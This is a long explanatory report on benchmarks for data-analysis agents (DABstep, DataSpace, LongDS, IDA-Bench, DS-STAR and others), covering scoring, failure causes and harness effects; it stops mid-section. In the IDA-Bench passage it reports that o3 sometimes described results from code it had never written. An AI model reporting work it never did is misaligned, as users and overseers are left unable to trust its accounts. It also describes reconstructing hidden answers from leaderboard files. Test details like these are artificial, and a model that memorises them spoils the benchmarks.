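Egg and colleagues created many versions of the same question by changing details such as the merchant or the month, to make lucky guesses and memorised answers less useful. The 450 tasks come from 95 core questions. Only 23 of these account for the 378 hard tasks, which leaves one core question for each of the 72 easy tasks.

Each hard core question therefore has about 16 versions on average. An agent that learns to answer one more core question reliably gains about 4.3 percentage points. Answering every version of three to four core questions would give about the same score as o4-mini's 55 correct answers. The gap of eight tasks between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 is about half the versions of one core question.

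The number of independent questions also affects how precise a score is. If the questions are a sample of the payments questions that an analyst might face, the standard error of a score $s$ from $m$ independent questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m}}$$

A score of 14.55% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points if the 378 questions are independent. If a model answers the versions of each core question either all correctly or all incorrectly, there are effectively only 23 independent questions, and the standard error is 7.4 points. The differences between the leading baselines would then be far too small to rank the models.

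Versions of the same question can succeed or fail together, but they don't always. Ye describes a family of 30 tasks about which business category or authorisation code would make a payment of a given size most expensive. Three of the four models never got more than three of these right in any setup, which lowered their scores on the full hard set by up to 8 points. But when Ye repeated a run of GLM-5.3-flash with almost the same setup, 94 of 401 tasks changed from right to wrong or the reverse, although overall accuracy moved only from 57.9% to 60.3%.

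Different core questions can also depend on the same rule. Of the 332 hard tasks in Ye's set, 294 are about fees. Some conditions in the fee table are lists, such as the business categories that a rule covers. An empty list means that the rule covers all of them, but the manual explains only blank fields and never mentions empty lists. Ye found that reading empty lists the other way would change the answers to 87 of the 97 tasks that require matching payments with fee rules. A single misreading could therefore make an agent fail almost a quarter of the hard set.

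The agent in the cookbook-shop run read the empty lists correctly and failed for another reason. Another agent could score just as badly only because it misreads them. A low score on the hard tasks shows that an agent can't reliably apply these fee rules, but correcting its understanding of one rule could raise the score a lot. A 20-point gain may therefore come from learning one convention of this dataset, and is weak evidence of a general improvement at multi-step analysis.

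### The leaderboard and version 2

Adyen keeps the official answers private, but they are not very hard to recover because the leaderboard publishes a file for each submission with its answers and the verdict on each one. Ye combined 2,199 of these files and reconstructed answers for 401 of the 450 tasks. Developers can therefore tune a system against most of the hidden test set without running the official scorer.

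The benchmark has two rankings, one unvalidated and one validated. Every submission first goes on the unvalidated ranking, and Adyen and Hugging Face have tried to validate those that reached the top ten. According to Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard*, validation confirms that the results came from a new approach using data-analysis agents. Validation uses no new questions, so even a validated score may partly reflect preparation for these 23.

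By August 2026, Adyen had closed the validated ranking to new entries, but the unvalidated one still accepted submissions. According to the leaderboard notice, a second version would come out "in the coming weeks", but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The launch post said that agents would eventually solve the first version, and that possible extensions included other industries, data too large to fit in memory, charts, and manuals that change over time. Several of these would require an agent to work out which document or version applies before calculating.

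## Benchmarks that scatter the evidence across many files and databases

Every question in DABstep uses the same seven files, so an agent's developers can learn in advance how those files fit together. Newer benchmarks vary the data and spread it across many files or databases. Before calculating anything, the agent has to find the relevant ones and match records that may use different names or codes.

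### A folder of files in, a table out

*DataSpace*, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) released in August, has 410 tasks about investment funds, shares, national economies and health care. Each task has its own folder, typically with 20 files. These include CSV or JSON tables, SQLite databases, long PDF and Markdown documents and sometimes a short video. The material is in a mixture of Chinese and English. The agent gets the question and the folder but isn't told which files matter. DataSpace was the official test for the KDD Cup 2026 competition for data agents.

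In one task, the agent has to list a company's frozen shareholdings that meet an alert threshold. A video, rather than the question, gives the company's code (600180) and the threshold (5% of total shares). The agent then has to filter a table in a SQLite database and return each matching shareholder, the number of shares, and the start and end dates.

Li and colleagues built the tasks from two older benchmarks that paired each question with a database and a correct query in SQL, the standard language for databases. They translated some of the material, took a sample of the rows, and ran the query on the sample to get the reference answer. Then they turned the tables into files. Two experts solved each task before seeing the reference answer, and the team repaired or removed any task they could not agree on.

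Most files in a folder are irrelevant to the task. Every folder contains CSV files, for example, but only 58 of the 410 tasks need one. A single type of file is enough for 276 tasks, and only 113 need a join. Many tasks therefore test whether an agent can find the right source more than whether it can combine several.

The answer is always a complete table. The scoring program ignores column names and column order, as well as row order unless the question specifies one. But the table must have the same number of rows and columns as the reference. Suppose the shop's owner asks which items sold in March and for how much. The right answer has three rows: mugs £128, teapots £150 and kettles £120. An agent would score zero if it added a third column with the quantities or counted the refunded mugs.

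### Six models and five harnesses

Li and colleagues first ran six models in the same simple ReAct harness, with at most 50 actions and 30 minutes per task.

| Model | Released | Tasks solved, of 410 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 272 | 66.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 265 | 64.63% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 219 | 53.41% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | April 2026 | 161 | 39.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 135 | 32.93% |
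| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 117 | 28.54% |

Grok 4.5's lead of seven tasks could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol used about a quarter as many tokens as Grok 4.5 and half as many actions. Five of the six models used more tokens on average on tasks they failed than on tasks they solved, up to 3.2 times as many, so long runs were often a sign that an agent was stuck.

All six models failed the same 76 tasks and solved the same 56. If they had succeeded and failed independently, they would have failed together on only about seven tasks and succeeded together on three or four. The models struggle with the same tasks, perhaps because those tasks are hard to analyse or because the models misread them in the same way.

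In a second comparison, Li and colleagues kept MiMo-V2.5 and changed the harness. Accuracy was 46.34% in Grok Build, 44.63% in Claude Code, 39.27% in their own harness, 34.88% in Codex and 30.98% in Smolagents. The model solved 63 more tasks in the best harness than in the worst. Each harness kept its own action limits and way of managing the model's context, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the software made the difference.

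It also doesn't show that Grok Build is the best harness for other models. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) paired each of three models with each of four harnesses. The benchmark has 344 tasks in 15 fields. Of these, 102 come from real work at the financial technology company Ant Group. A language model generated the rest, which experts then revised. The scores below are percentages and include partial credit on some tasks.

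| Harness | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 47.1 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| DA-Agent | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| Claude Code | 40.9 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Codex | 39.9 | 48.8 | 31.6 |

The models' average scores across the four harnesses are within three points of one another. Yet Codex produced both the best score, with Kimi-K2.5, and the worst, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Smolagents has the highest average here, although it was the weakest harness for MiMo-V2.5 on DataSpace.

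Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped early in Codex without producing a solution. It finished 88.1% of its runs in Codex and 99.7% in Claude Code. If the missing runs had scored as well as its Claude Code runs, that would explain only about a third of the 15-point gap, so the model and Codex must have been badly matched in other ways too. The researchers also reran tasks that had hit a limit, allowing more steps or more time, but scores did not improve significantly. Fewer than 0.6% of tasks had reached the overall limit.

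### Right numbers in the wrong columns

Li and colleagues examined 136 of Grok 4.5's 138 failures. GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each run and proposed which mistake was the earliest that the agent never corrected. A researcher then checked the evidence and confirmed or changed that diagnosis.

| Where the run first went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out the final table | 71 | 52.2% |
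| Understanding what the question asked for | 31 | 22.8% |
| Interpreting or matching values | 12 | 8.8% |
| Reading values from the right source | 9 | 6.6% |
| Calculating | 5 | 3.7% |
| Stopping or submitting | 5 | 3.7% |
| Choosing the source | 3 | 2.2% |

In 60 cases the agent had the correct result but submitted it with extra or missing columns. In another 17 it misunderstood which output the question required, for example by using the wrong unit for each row. Together these make up 56.6% of the audited failures. The agent hardly ever chose the wrong file of about 20 available, and it rarely calculated incorrectly once it had the right values.

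If a more lenient scorer had accepted all 60 tables with the wrong columns, Grok 4.5 would have scored 81% instead of 66%. This 15-point difference is an upper limit on the effect of the strict format, because some of those tables should have failed anyway. A missing column leaves out something the user asked for, while an extra one is usually harmless to a person, though it may break a program that expects a fixed layout. Li and colleagues count the two together, so we can't tell how many of the 60 tables would have satisfied a user.

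Neither kind is evidence that Grok 4.5 can't carry out a multi-step analysis, since it did so in these runs. The 17 misunderstandings are different, because an agent that calculates one figure per month when the question calls for one per fund has planned the wrong analysis, even if the scoring program can't distinguish its table from one with a formatting mistake.

Column errors may also explain part of the "hard core" of 76 tasks that no model solved. Grok 4.5 had 77 failures involving columns or row structure, but other models solved only 62 of all the tasks it failed. At least 15 of those 77 failures were therefore on tasks that no model solved.

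A similar cause might explain an odd pattern in Claude Sonnet 5's results. It got 49.3% of tasks right when the answer had several columns but only 15.2% when it had one. Single-column questions are unlikely to be so much harder to analyse. The model may have tended to add a label or a supporting figure to short answers, which would be helpful in conversation but would fail the task here. Nobody has audited its failures, though, and Grok 4.5 did about equally well on both kinds of task.

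### Mismatched codes and dates in free text

Failures look different on the Data Agent Benchmark, from *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers based the benchmark on interviews with business customers of Hasura, which sells a data agent, and built it by making public datasets messier. Each question needs at least two databases, often of different types. The same book might be `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in the other, and its language might appear only in a sentence describing the book.

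The first version, from March 2026, had 54 questions on 12 datasets. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 38% of its attempts correct. With 50 attempts per question, no agent answered more than 69% of the questions correctly at least once. An enlarged version later in 2026 has 104 questions on 17 datasets. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 57% on this version, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a ReAct loop 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code 48%. The questions changed along with the models, so the rise from 38% to 57% doesn't measure progress. These three agents also used different harnesses, so their scores don't compare the models alone. In a smaller test on 54 of the cheaper questions, all in one ReAct harness, GPT-5.2 scored 29%, Claude Opus 4.6 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60%.

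None of the three agents in the main test ever solved a question about patents. The patent records contain dates in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and the agents tried to extract them with regular expressions (text-matching patterns). No pattern they wrote covered every form. A model can easily read either date, but a pattern has to work on every row without the model reading that row. In another dataset, a pattern that searched for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and silently gave patients the wrong sex. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ever used a language model instead of a regular expression to extract values from text, and only on one dataset. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made extraction tools, which would change the harness.

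GPT-5 classified a sample of 196 failed runs. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, it attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to using the wrong data. A second model, GPT-5.4, attributed 44% to implementation and 42% to planning, so the balance between the two is uncertain. Using the wrong data was much less common in both classifications. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026), a note on a talk by Shankar, adds that agents often kept to their initial plan after the data had contradicted it. The note gives no count, but checking the plan against the data should catch this kind of error.

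Calculation causes under 4% of failures on one benchmark, while implementation causes most failures on another, partly because the two benchmarks categorize errors differently. Ma and colleagues count a pattern that extracts the wrong part of a sentence as faulty implementation, but Li and colleagues would classify it as a failure to read the source. Scoring also contributes to the difference, because Ma and colleagues adjusted their checks to accept different valid answer formats, which left agents fewer ways to fail after getting the right result.

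### One wrong table upstream

Some data work produces many tables that feed into one another. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this kind of work with 110 data engineering tasks, and also includes 100 open-ended analysis tasks. Thirty of the engineering tasks require the agent to build a whole pipeline, averaging 37 code files that clean raw tables, combine them and calculate business figures.

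Lei and colleagues score the same pipeline in two ways. For the component score, they test each part with correct inputs, even if the agent's earlier parts were wrong. For the cascading failure score, a part earns nothing if anything it depends on is wrong. In December 2025, GPT-5 had a component score of 62.0 and a cascading failure score of 30.8, so it lost about half of its credit to errors in earlier parts.

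They conclude that the main bottleneck is coordinating the whole pipeline, but compounding errors alone could produce a drop of this size. If every part has an independent 62% chance of being right, a part that depends on one earlier part earns credit 38% of the time ($0.62^2$), and a part that depends on two earns it 24% of the time ($0.62^3$). Agents also often got the dependencies wrong, for example by leaving out a table that a later step needed, which is better evidence for a coordination problem. Lei and colleagues report rates of such errors above 65% for every model.

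The strictest measure requires every part to be correct. On tasks that involved changing an existing pipeline, GPT-5 scored 20% on this measure and no other model exceeded 12%.

The open-ended tasks have no single right answer, so a language model grades each report against criteria that allow for several valid approaches. GPT-5 scored 50.8 out of 100 in the researchers' own harness and 47.0 in the OpenHands harness. Agents did better at describing what had happened than at explaining why or recommending what to do. Lei and colleagues' leaderboard lists only models from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

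### Results from newer models

The results above for these four benchmarks don't include the strongest models of November 2026. The closest comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, which has 80 private tasks on spreadsheets and documents. Each model attempts every task five times, and the main score is the share of tasks on which all five answers are correct. Claude Opus 5 led at launch with 54%, and GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with 62.5%.

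A different model, Inkling 2 Small, has the highest average success rate on a single attempt, at 71.3%, so which model is best depends on how much consistency matters. Even the most consistent model fails at least once in five attempts on more than a third of the tasks. These scores can't be applied to DataSpace, where the agent has to search a larger folder and return a whole table.

### Difficult features that occur together

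Broken down by task label, DataSpace's results show lower accuracy for all six models on tasks that needed a join and on tasks that needed more than one type of file.

| Model | No join | Join | Difference | One file type | Several | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 69.0% | 59.3% | −9.7 | 68.8% | 61.2% | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 56.6% | −11.1 | 65.2% | 63.4% | −1.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6% | 42.5% | −15.1 | 58.0% | 44.0% | −14.0 |
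| MiMo-V2.5 | 42.8% | 30.1% | −12.7 | 43.8% | 29.9% | −13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.4% | 18.6% | −19.8 | 37.3% | 23.9% | −13.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.6% | 20.4% | −11.2 | 32.6% | 20.1% | −12.5 |

Li and colleagues call these differences descriptive rather than causal. A question that needs only one table usually can't involve several file types, unless a video supplies a condition. Questions that combine tables are therefore more likely to involve several file types too, so the difference reported for each difficulty may partly reflect the other. Questions that combine tables probably also have more conditions and more columns to get right. Agreement among the six models doesn't remove this problem, because they all attempted the same 113 join tasks.

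Suppose joins made no difference to accuracy, and an agent correctly answered 70% of questions that didn't need a PDF and 50% of those that did. If 60% of join questions needed a PDF but only 20% of the others did, the agent would score 58% on join questions and 66% on the others. A reader could easily mistake that eight-point gap for the effect of joins.

The video results are a real example of the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.2% of the tasks that needed a video and 62.0% of those that did not. Needing a video is unlikely to make a task easier, but Li and colleagues chose some of the video tasks for their simple questions and short answers, which may explain the higher score. Folder size was only weakly related to success, and accuracy did not fall steadily as folders grew.

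AgenticDataBench tries to identify why agents fail by labelling the skills that each task requires, from a list of 433. Aligning and merging data had one of the lowest scores across all agents, which is consistent with the results for joins. But an average task needs 23.5 skills, and a language model decides which of them went wrong, keeping its scores consistent with the score for the whole task. A skill that appears mainly in hard tasks could therefore get a low score even if agents usually perform it well.

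Every question in the Data Agent Benchmark uses more than one database, so its scores can't show how much using several databases lowers an agent's performance. In the enlarged version, 73% of questions have mismatched codes and 84% have values embedded in text, so at least 57% have both.

Changing one feature while keeping the question the same gives stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues did this by removing the hints that warn agents about problems in the data. Average accuracy changed by no more than four points, but the hints had opposite effects on different questions. On a government spending dataset, agents without the hints never noticed the damaged codes and returned wrong answers. On a question about sales records, a hint about damage elsewhere in the dataset led an agent to abandon a correct answer.

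The same approach could work for joins. DataSpace's software already converts one database into different file types, so its developers could give an agent the same question twice, once with two separate tables and once with those tables already joined. Any consistent difference in accuracy would be due to the join.

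## Benchmarks of long sessions in which later answers depend on earlier ones

Most of the tasks described so far end with a single answer. In an analyst's work, one answer usually prompts the next question, which often relies on an earlier filter or definition that nobody repeats. The agent then has to keep the analytical state correct over dozens of requests, and a mistake can affect many later answers.

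### Sessions made from Kaggle notebooks

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced LongDS, the most detailed test of this. Its 68 sessions contain 2,225 requests, about 33 each, in fields such as business, education and geoscience. The agent can see the conversation so far and works in a notebook that keeps its variables from one request to the next.

Xu and colleagues started from 77 notebooks published on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions and datasets. They turned three into sessions by hand, then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex convert the rest in the same way. Expert reviewers checked that each request needed the earlier ones it was supposed to depend on. The team dropped nine sessions with problems it couldn't fix. It also removed redundant reminders of earlier filters and definitions, then checked that each request still had only one right answer.

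On average, a request depends directly on 2.9 earlier ones, and the furthest of these is 11.3 requests back. Remembering the published notebooks doesn't help a model much, since GPT-5.4 answered 1.7% of requests correctly without the data files.

### Updates, what-if changes and rollbacks

In one session of 36 requests, the agent looks for promising markets for Netflix. The first request is to build tables from the raw files. The second is an update, which changes the state until a later request changes it again. This update adds an early list of candidate markets, and the third request uses that list without repeating it.

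By request 18 the agent has scored the markets on long films, and the user asks what would happen with a different cutoff for film length. The change is temporary, so later requests should use the old cutoff again. This is easy to get wrong in a notebook, because if the agent overwrites the variable that held the old cutoff, later code will use the new value without any error message.

Request 24 is a rollback. By then the analysis has added a penalty related to how concentrated a market's directors are, and the user wants to see its effect. The agent has to go back to the scores from request 12, before the penalty, but apply them to the top markets from request 23, so the request also combines two states. An agent that took both the scores and the markets from request 12, or both from request 23, would return a normal-looking table with the wrong contents.

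### Scores and how they fall

Xu and colleagues ran five models in a ReAct harness that allowed up to 40 steps per request. An answer counts as correct only if every requested value is right, so one wrong figure in a ranked list makes the whole answer incorrect. The table shows the average score per session, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | Steps per session |
|---|---|---|---|
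| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.45% | 41.8–55.0% | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.50% | 36.1–50.9% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.56% | 34.8–48.4% | 170 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 39.72% | 33.1–46.3% | 115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.97% | 25.7–38.4% | 133 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the first four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower. This is only weak evidence that extra steps don't help, because the two models differ in many other ways. A fairer test would give one model different step limits.

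Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a session than in the first. It also varied by type of request: across the five models, it was 44.4% for requests that set up something new, 32.2% for updates, 28.5% for what-if changes and 22.2% for rollbacks. Xu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at building a state than at revising or restoring one. But part of the low rollback score may reflect timing, because a rollback needs an earlier state to return to and so probably comes later in a session, when agents do worse anyway.

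Agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request in the late stage of a session than in the early stage. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents rely on what they have already built and check it less. Agents may also have less left to do once they have loaded and cleaned the data.

The harness probably causes some of the errors. On a sample of 12 sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% in Codex with high reasoning effort and 57.0% in the ReAct harness. The sample is small, and the reasoning setting may have contributed to the difference.

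*StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported 47.14% for GPT-5.5 and 44.33% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the same benchmark, also in a ReAct-style harness. But its score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 44.53%, is 12.6 points above the figure in the table. When Xu and colleagues ran that model three times, its score varied by only about a point, so the two teams' setups must have differed in some way that affected the scores. Neither team tested the strongest models of November 2026.

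### One mistake and five wrong answers

An agent's score can fall even when its reasoning isn't getting worse. Suppose the owner of the shop asks eight questions in a row about March, and the agent's only mistake is to count the refunded mugs as sales in its third answer. It does everything else correctly, using its own earlier results.

| Request | Right answer | Agent's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
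| 1. How many orders came in? | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2. What was the largest one worth? | £120 | £120 | 1 |
| 3. What were total sales? | £398 | £438 | 0 |
| 4. What was the average sale? | £79.60 | £73.00 | 0 |
| 5. Which item brought in the most? | teapots, £150 | mugs, £168 | 0 |
| 6. What share of sales was that? | 37.7% | 38.4% | 0 |
| 7. What if kettles had cost £45? | £413 | £453 | 0 |
| 8. How many teapots were sold? | 6 | 6 | 1 |

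The agent handled seven of the eight requests correctly, but only three of its eight final answers were right. It got both of the first two answers right but only one of the next six, although it handled the last request no worse than the first.

Over a longer session the effect can be very large. If an agent handles 94% of requests correctly when it starts from correct results, and each answer in a 33-request session needs all the earlier ones to be right, its accuracy would be about 88% over the first three requests and 14% over the last three. That is a fall of roughly 75 points, and the average would be 41%. The five models in LongDS also averaged 41%, but their scores fell by less. In real sessions, answers depend on fewer of the earlier ones, and some, like the number of teapots, don't depend on the mistake at all. Still, compounding alone could produce a fall as large as the one Xu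 and colleagues found.

### Inherited mistakes or worse reasoning

Xu and colleagues used Codex, running on GPT-5.5, to label the causes of 3,207 wrong answers from 33 sessions. They count three kinds of failure as long-horizon errors: forgetting an earlier rule, using the wrong state, and building correctly on a wrong earlier result (a cascade error). These errors made up between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of a model's failures, and cascade errors were the largest group. People who labelled 200 of the answers without seeing Codex's labels chose the same main cause 81.5% of the time.

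These percentages show how far mistakes spread better than they show what causes them. A cascade error has an earlier cause, which could be an ordinary coding mistake or a misunderstood term rather than poor memory or poor tracking of the state. In the shop example, four of the five wrong answers are cascade errors, so 80% of the failures would count as long-horizon. But the agent's only mistake was to misapply one definition, which it could just as easily have done in a session with a single question.

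Codex also had to judge whether each answer would have been right if the earlier result had been right. Nobody reran the request with the correct result. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's answers failed 55 percentage points more often when an earlier answer they depended on was wrong. This doesn't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones either, because harder sessions produce more mistakes both early and late.

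Xu and colleagues came closest to an experiment when they cleared the code environment partway through 63 GPT-5.4 sessions, once in each, after request 2, 4, 6 or 15. The agent lost all its variables and intermediate tables but kept the conversation. Having to rebuild the tables might help if a faulty one was spoiling later answers, but the agent would lose useful work if they were correct.

Clearing the environment slightly improved accuracy in sessions where the agent otherwise got up to 70% of the remaining requests right, but substantially reduced it in sessions where the agent otherwise got more than 70% right. Xu and colleagues see a trade-off between recovering from a corrupted state and preserving a good one.

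Some of this pattern would appear even if clearing the environment had no effect, because the researchers sorted the sessions by their first-run scores and then compared the second run with those same scores. A session that scored 10% partly through bad luck will tend to do better the next time, and one that scored 95% partly through good luck will tend to do worse. A third run without clearing would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Clearing probably caused at least part of the large drop in the good sessions, because an agent that has to rebuild a dozen tables from a long conversation has many new chances to make a mistake.

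The experiment also leaves the agent's old code and answers in view, so the agent can copy the same faulty filter into the new environment, and self-conditioning could continue. A cleaner test would load the correct tables and definitions before each request, much as DAComp's component score tests each part of a pipeline with correct inputs. This should be possible because LongDS already has reference code for every request. If accuracy then stayed level through the session, the original decline would be due to inherited mistakes. If it still fell, either the agent would be getting worse as the conversation grew, or the later requests would be harder in themselves.

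LongDS gives good evidence that agents lose track of long analyses and that early mistakes account for a good part of the 47-point fall. It doesn't show how much of the fall would remain without those mistakes.

### IDA-Bench and the single final score

An earlier benchmark, *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), scores each session as a whole. Its 25 tasks are made from recent Kaggle notebooks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the user. The simulated user has notes on the original analyst's decisions, about eight per task, and gives them to the agent as instructions during the session. The agent has to finish with a file of predictions, and it passes if they are at least as accurate as the human notebook's.

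Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each passed 10 of the 25 tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed only one, mainly because it rarely submitted a valid file. In some runs it described results from code it had never written. All four models are from the first half of 2025.

Because only the final file counts, the score can't show which request went wrong. An agent could also ignore some instructions and still pass if another method worked as well. The researchers learned more about the failures by reading the transcripts. In one session, DeepSeek-R1 began by predicting a simple median and kept using medians instead of building a proper model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished one analysis before the user could suggest improvements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, asked for approval so often that it sometimes reached the limit of 30 exchanges, which partly explains a few of its failures.

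In the transcripts, a crash sometimes also started a cascade of errors. When a block of code stopped halfway, an agent sometimes carried on as if the whole block had run, and its next block failed because a variable didn't exist. That failure produces another error message, but if the crashed block was supposed to replace an existing table, the next block would run on the old table without an error.

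### One question delivered in pieces

A study of simpler conversations provides better evidence on early attempts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete questions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks to find "large stores" and only later explains that size means the number of products and that a large store has more than the average. A model that writes its database query after the first message has to guess both the measure of size and the cutoff.

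The study covered 15 models and six kinds of task. On average, models lost 39% of their score when they received the question in pieces over separate messages. GPT-4.1 got 93.0% of database queries right from the complete question and 46.0% from the pieces. It got 86.5% when it received the same pieces as a list in one message, so rewording the question into pieces explains only a small part of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

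The models had become much less consistent. A model's score in its better attempts at a question fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled. Models often proposed a full answer too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and then built on that answer when given the real details.

Repeating the information helped only partly. In a follow-up on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when it got the pieces one by one, 76.6% when a final message listed them all again, and 90.9% when that list was the only message. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so the 14-point difference must come from the conversation before the list, which included its own wrong attempts. The conversation even had an advantage, because a model could answer several times and its best answer counted, as Laban and colleagues explain in the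 2026 version of the paper.

This differs from LongDS, where each request is a complete question and the difficulty is knowing which earlier results and definitions apply. In both, a wrong early answer stays in the conversation and the model builds on it. Laban and colleagues also tried a task without that feature, translating a document two sentences at a time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when given the whole document at once. Having several messages in a conversation is therefore not a problem in itself, though these conversations were far shorter than a session of 33 requests.

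Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

The loss may have more to do with how models handle conversations than with how well they reason. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models, without using a stronger model as a teacher, to respond to a question split across several messages as they already did to the same question in one message. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores, so they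 had already been able to solve most of these problems.

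## Tests of systems built to raise the success rate

In early 2025 the best agent solved 14.55% of DABstep's hard tasks, and in March 2026 NVIDIA reported 89.95%. NVIDIA's system answers the questions with a small model, so better models can't fully explain the gain. Developers have tried to fix the failures described so far by guiding the agent's planning, checking results along the way, storing rules and functions in advance, and letting the agent undo its mistakes. Some of these changes also give the agent more attempts or more time, which could raise its score on its own.

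### DS-STAR plans one step at a time

In DS-STAR, a Google system, one model plays several roles in turn. Before any planning, it writes a short script for every file, and the harness runs the script to print the file's structure and main contents. These descriptions go into the later prompts. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, then have the system repeat a loop:

1. A planner proposes a single step, such as loading a table.
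2. A coder turns the plan so far into a program, and the harness runs it.
3. A verifier reads the question, the plan, the code and its output, and decides whether the plan is sufficient to answer the question.
4. If it isn't, a router decides whether the plan needs another step or contains a wrong one. If a step is wrong, the harness deletes it along with everything after it, and the planner writes a new step.

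The loop stops when the verifier accepts the plan or after 20 rounds. Google's blog post about the system, *DS-STAR* (Yoon and Nam, 2025), gives the limit as 10. The system deletes wrong steps instead of editing them because Nam and colleagues found that edited steps tended to become too complicated, and the router then flagged them again. When a program crashes, the model gets the error message and the file descriptions, so it can look up the correct name of a missing column.

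With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DS-STAR solved 171 of DABstep's 378 hard tasks (45.24%). The same model solved 38 (10.05%) in a ReAct loop. DS-STAR also raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate on these tasks from 5.56% in a ReAct loop to 28.57%.

DS-STAR's gains were much smaller on benchmarks other than DABstep. Nam and colleagues compared it with DA-Agent, another data-analysis harness, with both running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On DABstep's hard tasks, DS-STAR scored 45.24% and DA-Agent scored 22.49%. On KramaBench, where the agent may have to find the right files among more than 1,500, the scores were 44.69% and 39.79%. On DA-Code, a set of 500 data-science tasks, they were 38.5% and 37.0%. DABstep's hard tasks are versions of only 23 core questions, so a design that happens to suit a few of those questions can solve dozens more tasks.

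### What DS-STAR loses without each part

Nam and colleagues removed or weakened one part at a time and ran the hard tasks again.

| Version of DS-STAR | Hard tasks solved, of 378 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 171 | 45.24% |
| Verifier sees only the question and the plan | 166 | 43.92% |
| Verifier runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model | 161 | 42.59% |
| No router, so the plan can only grow | 151 | 39.95% |
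| No verifier, and the whole plan written at once | 131 | 34.66% |
| No file descriptions | 102 | 26.98% |

The file descriptions made the largest difference. In one task, an agent had to rank countries by the average value of a merchant's NexPay transactions. The ReAct agent had no information that "NexPay" was a value in the card scheme column, so it treated the question as flawed and left out the filter. Its code ran but returned a wrong list. DS-STAR had a description of the file and filtered correctly. The ReAct agent could have printed the column's values in one more step. DS-STAR makes that step compulsory, so the gain comes from decomposition that the designers did in advance.

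The effect of the verifier is harder to interpret because the version without it also wrote the complete plan at the start, and it treated code that ran as a success. The loss of 40 tasks therefore reflects both the missing verifier and the different planning. Results from the two versions with a weaker verifier suggest that the verifier helps mainly by keeping the planner going until the plan is complete, rather than by catching errors. A verifier that sees only the question and the plan can notice a missing step but not a badly written filter or an implausible total, yet hiding the code and output from it lost only five tasks.

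This would also explain why silent errors were so common when Yan and colleagues ran DS-STAR, even with up to 25 rounds per task.

Small differences in the table mean little. Without the router, the system solved 20 fewer tasks, which is not much more than the number of versions of one core question.

Extra computation explains only part of DS-STAR's lead over the ReAct loop. On ten development tasks, DS-STAR cost $0.23 per task and the ReAct loop $0.09, mostly because the file descriptions made the prompts longer. For a little more than the price of one DS-STAR run, a user could therefore run the ReAct agent three times. If every hard task gave that agent the same 10.05% chance and somebody could always pick out a correct answer, three attempts would solve

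$$1 - (1 - 0.1005)^3 \approx 27\%$$

of the tasks. This is the most favourable case, since real tasks differ in difficulty and nobody can always pick the right answer, but it is still far below 45%. Within DS-STAR, however, more rounds did help. Hard tasks needed 5.6 rounds on average, and accuracy on them rose each time the researchers raised the limit, from 5 rounds up to 20.

### Functions written from solved examples

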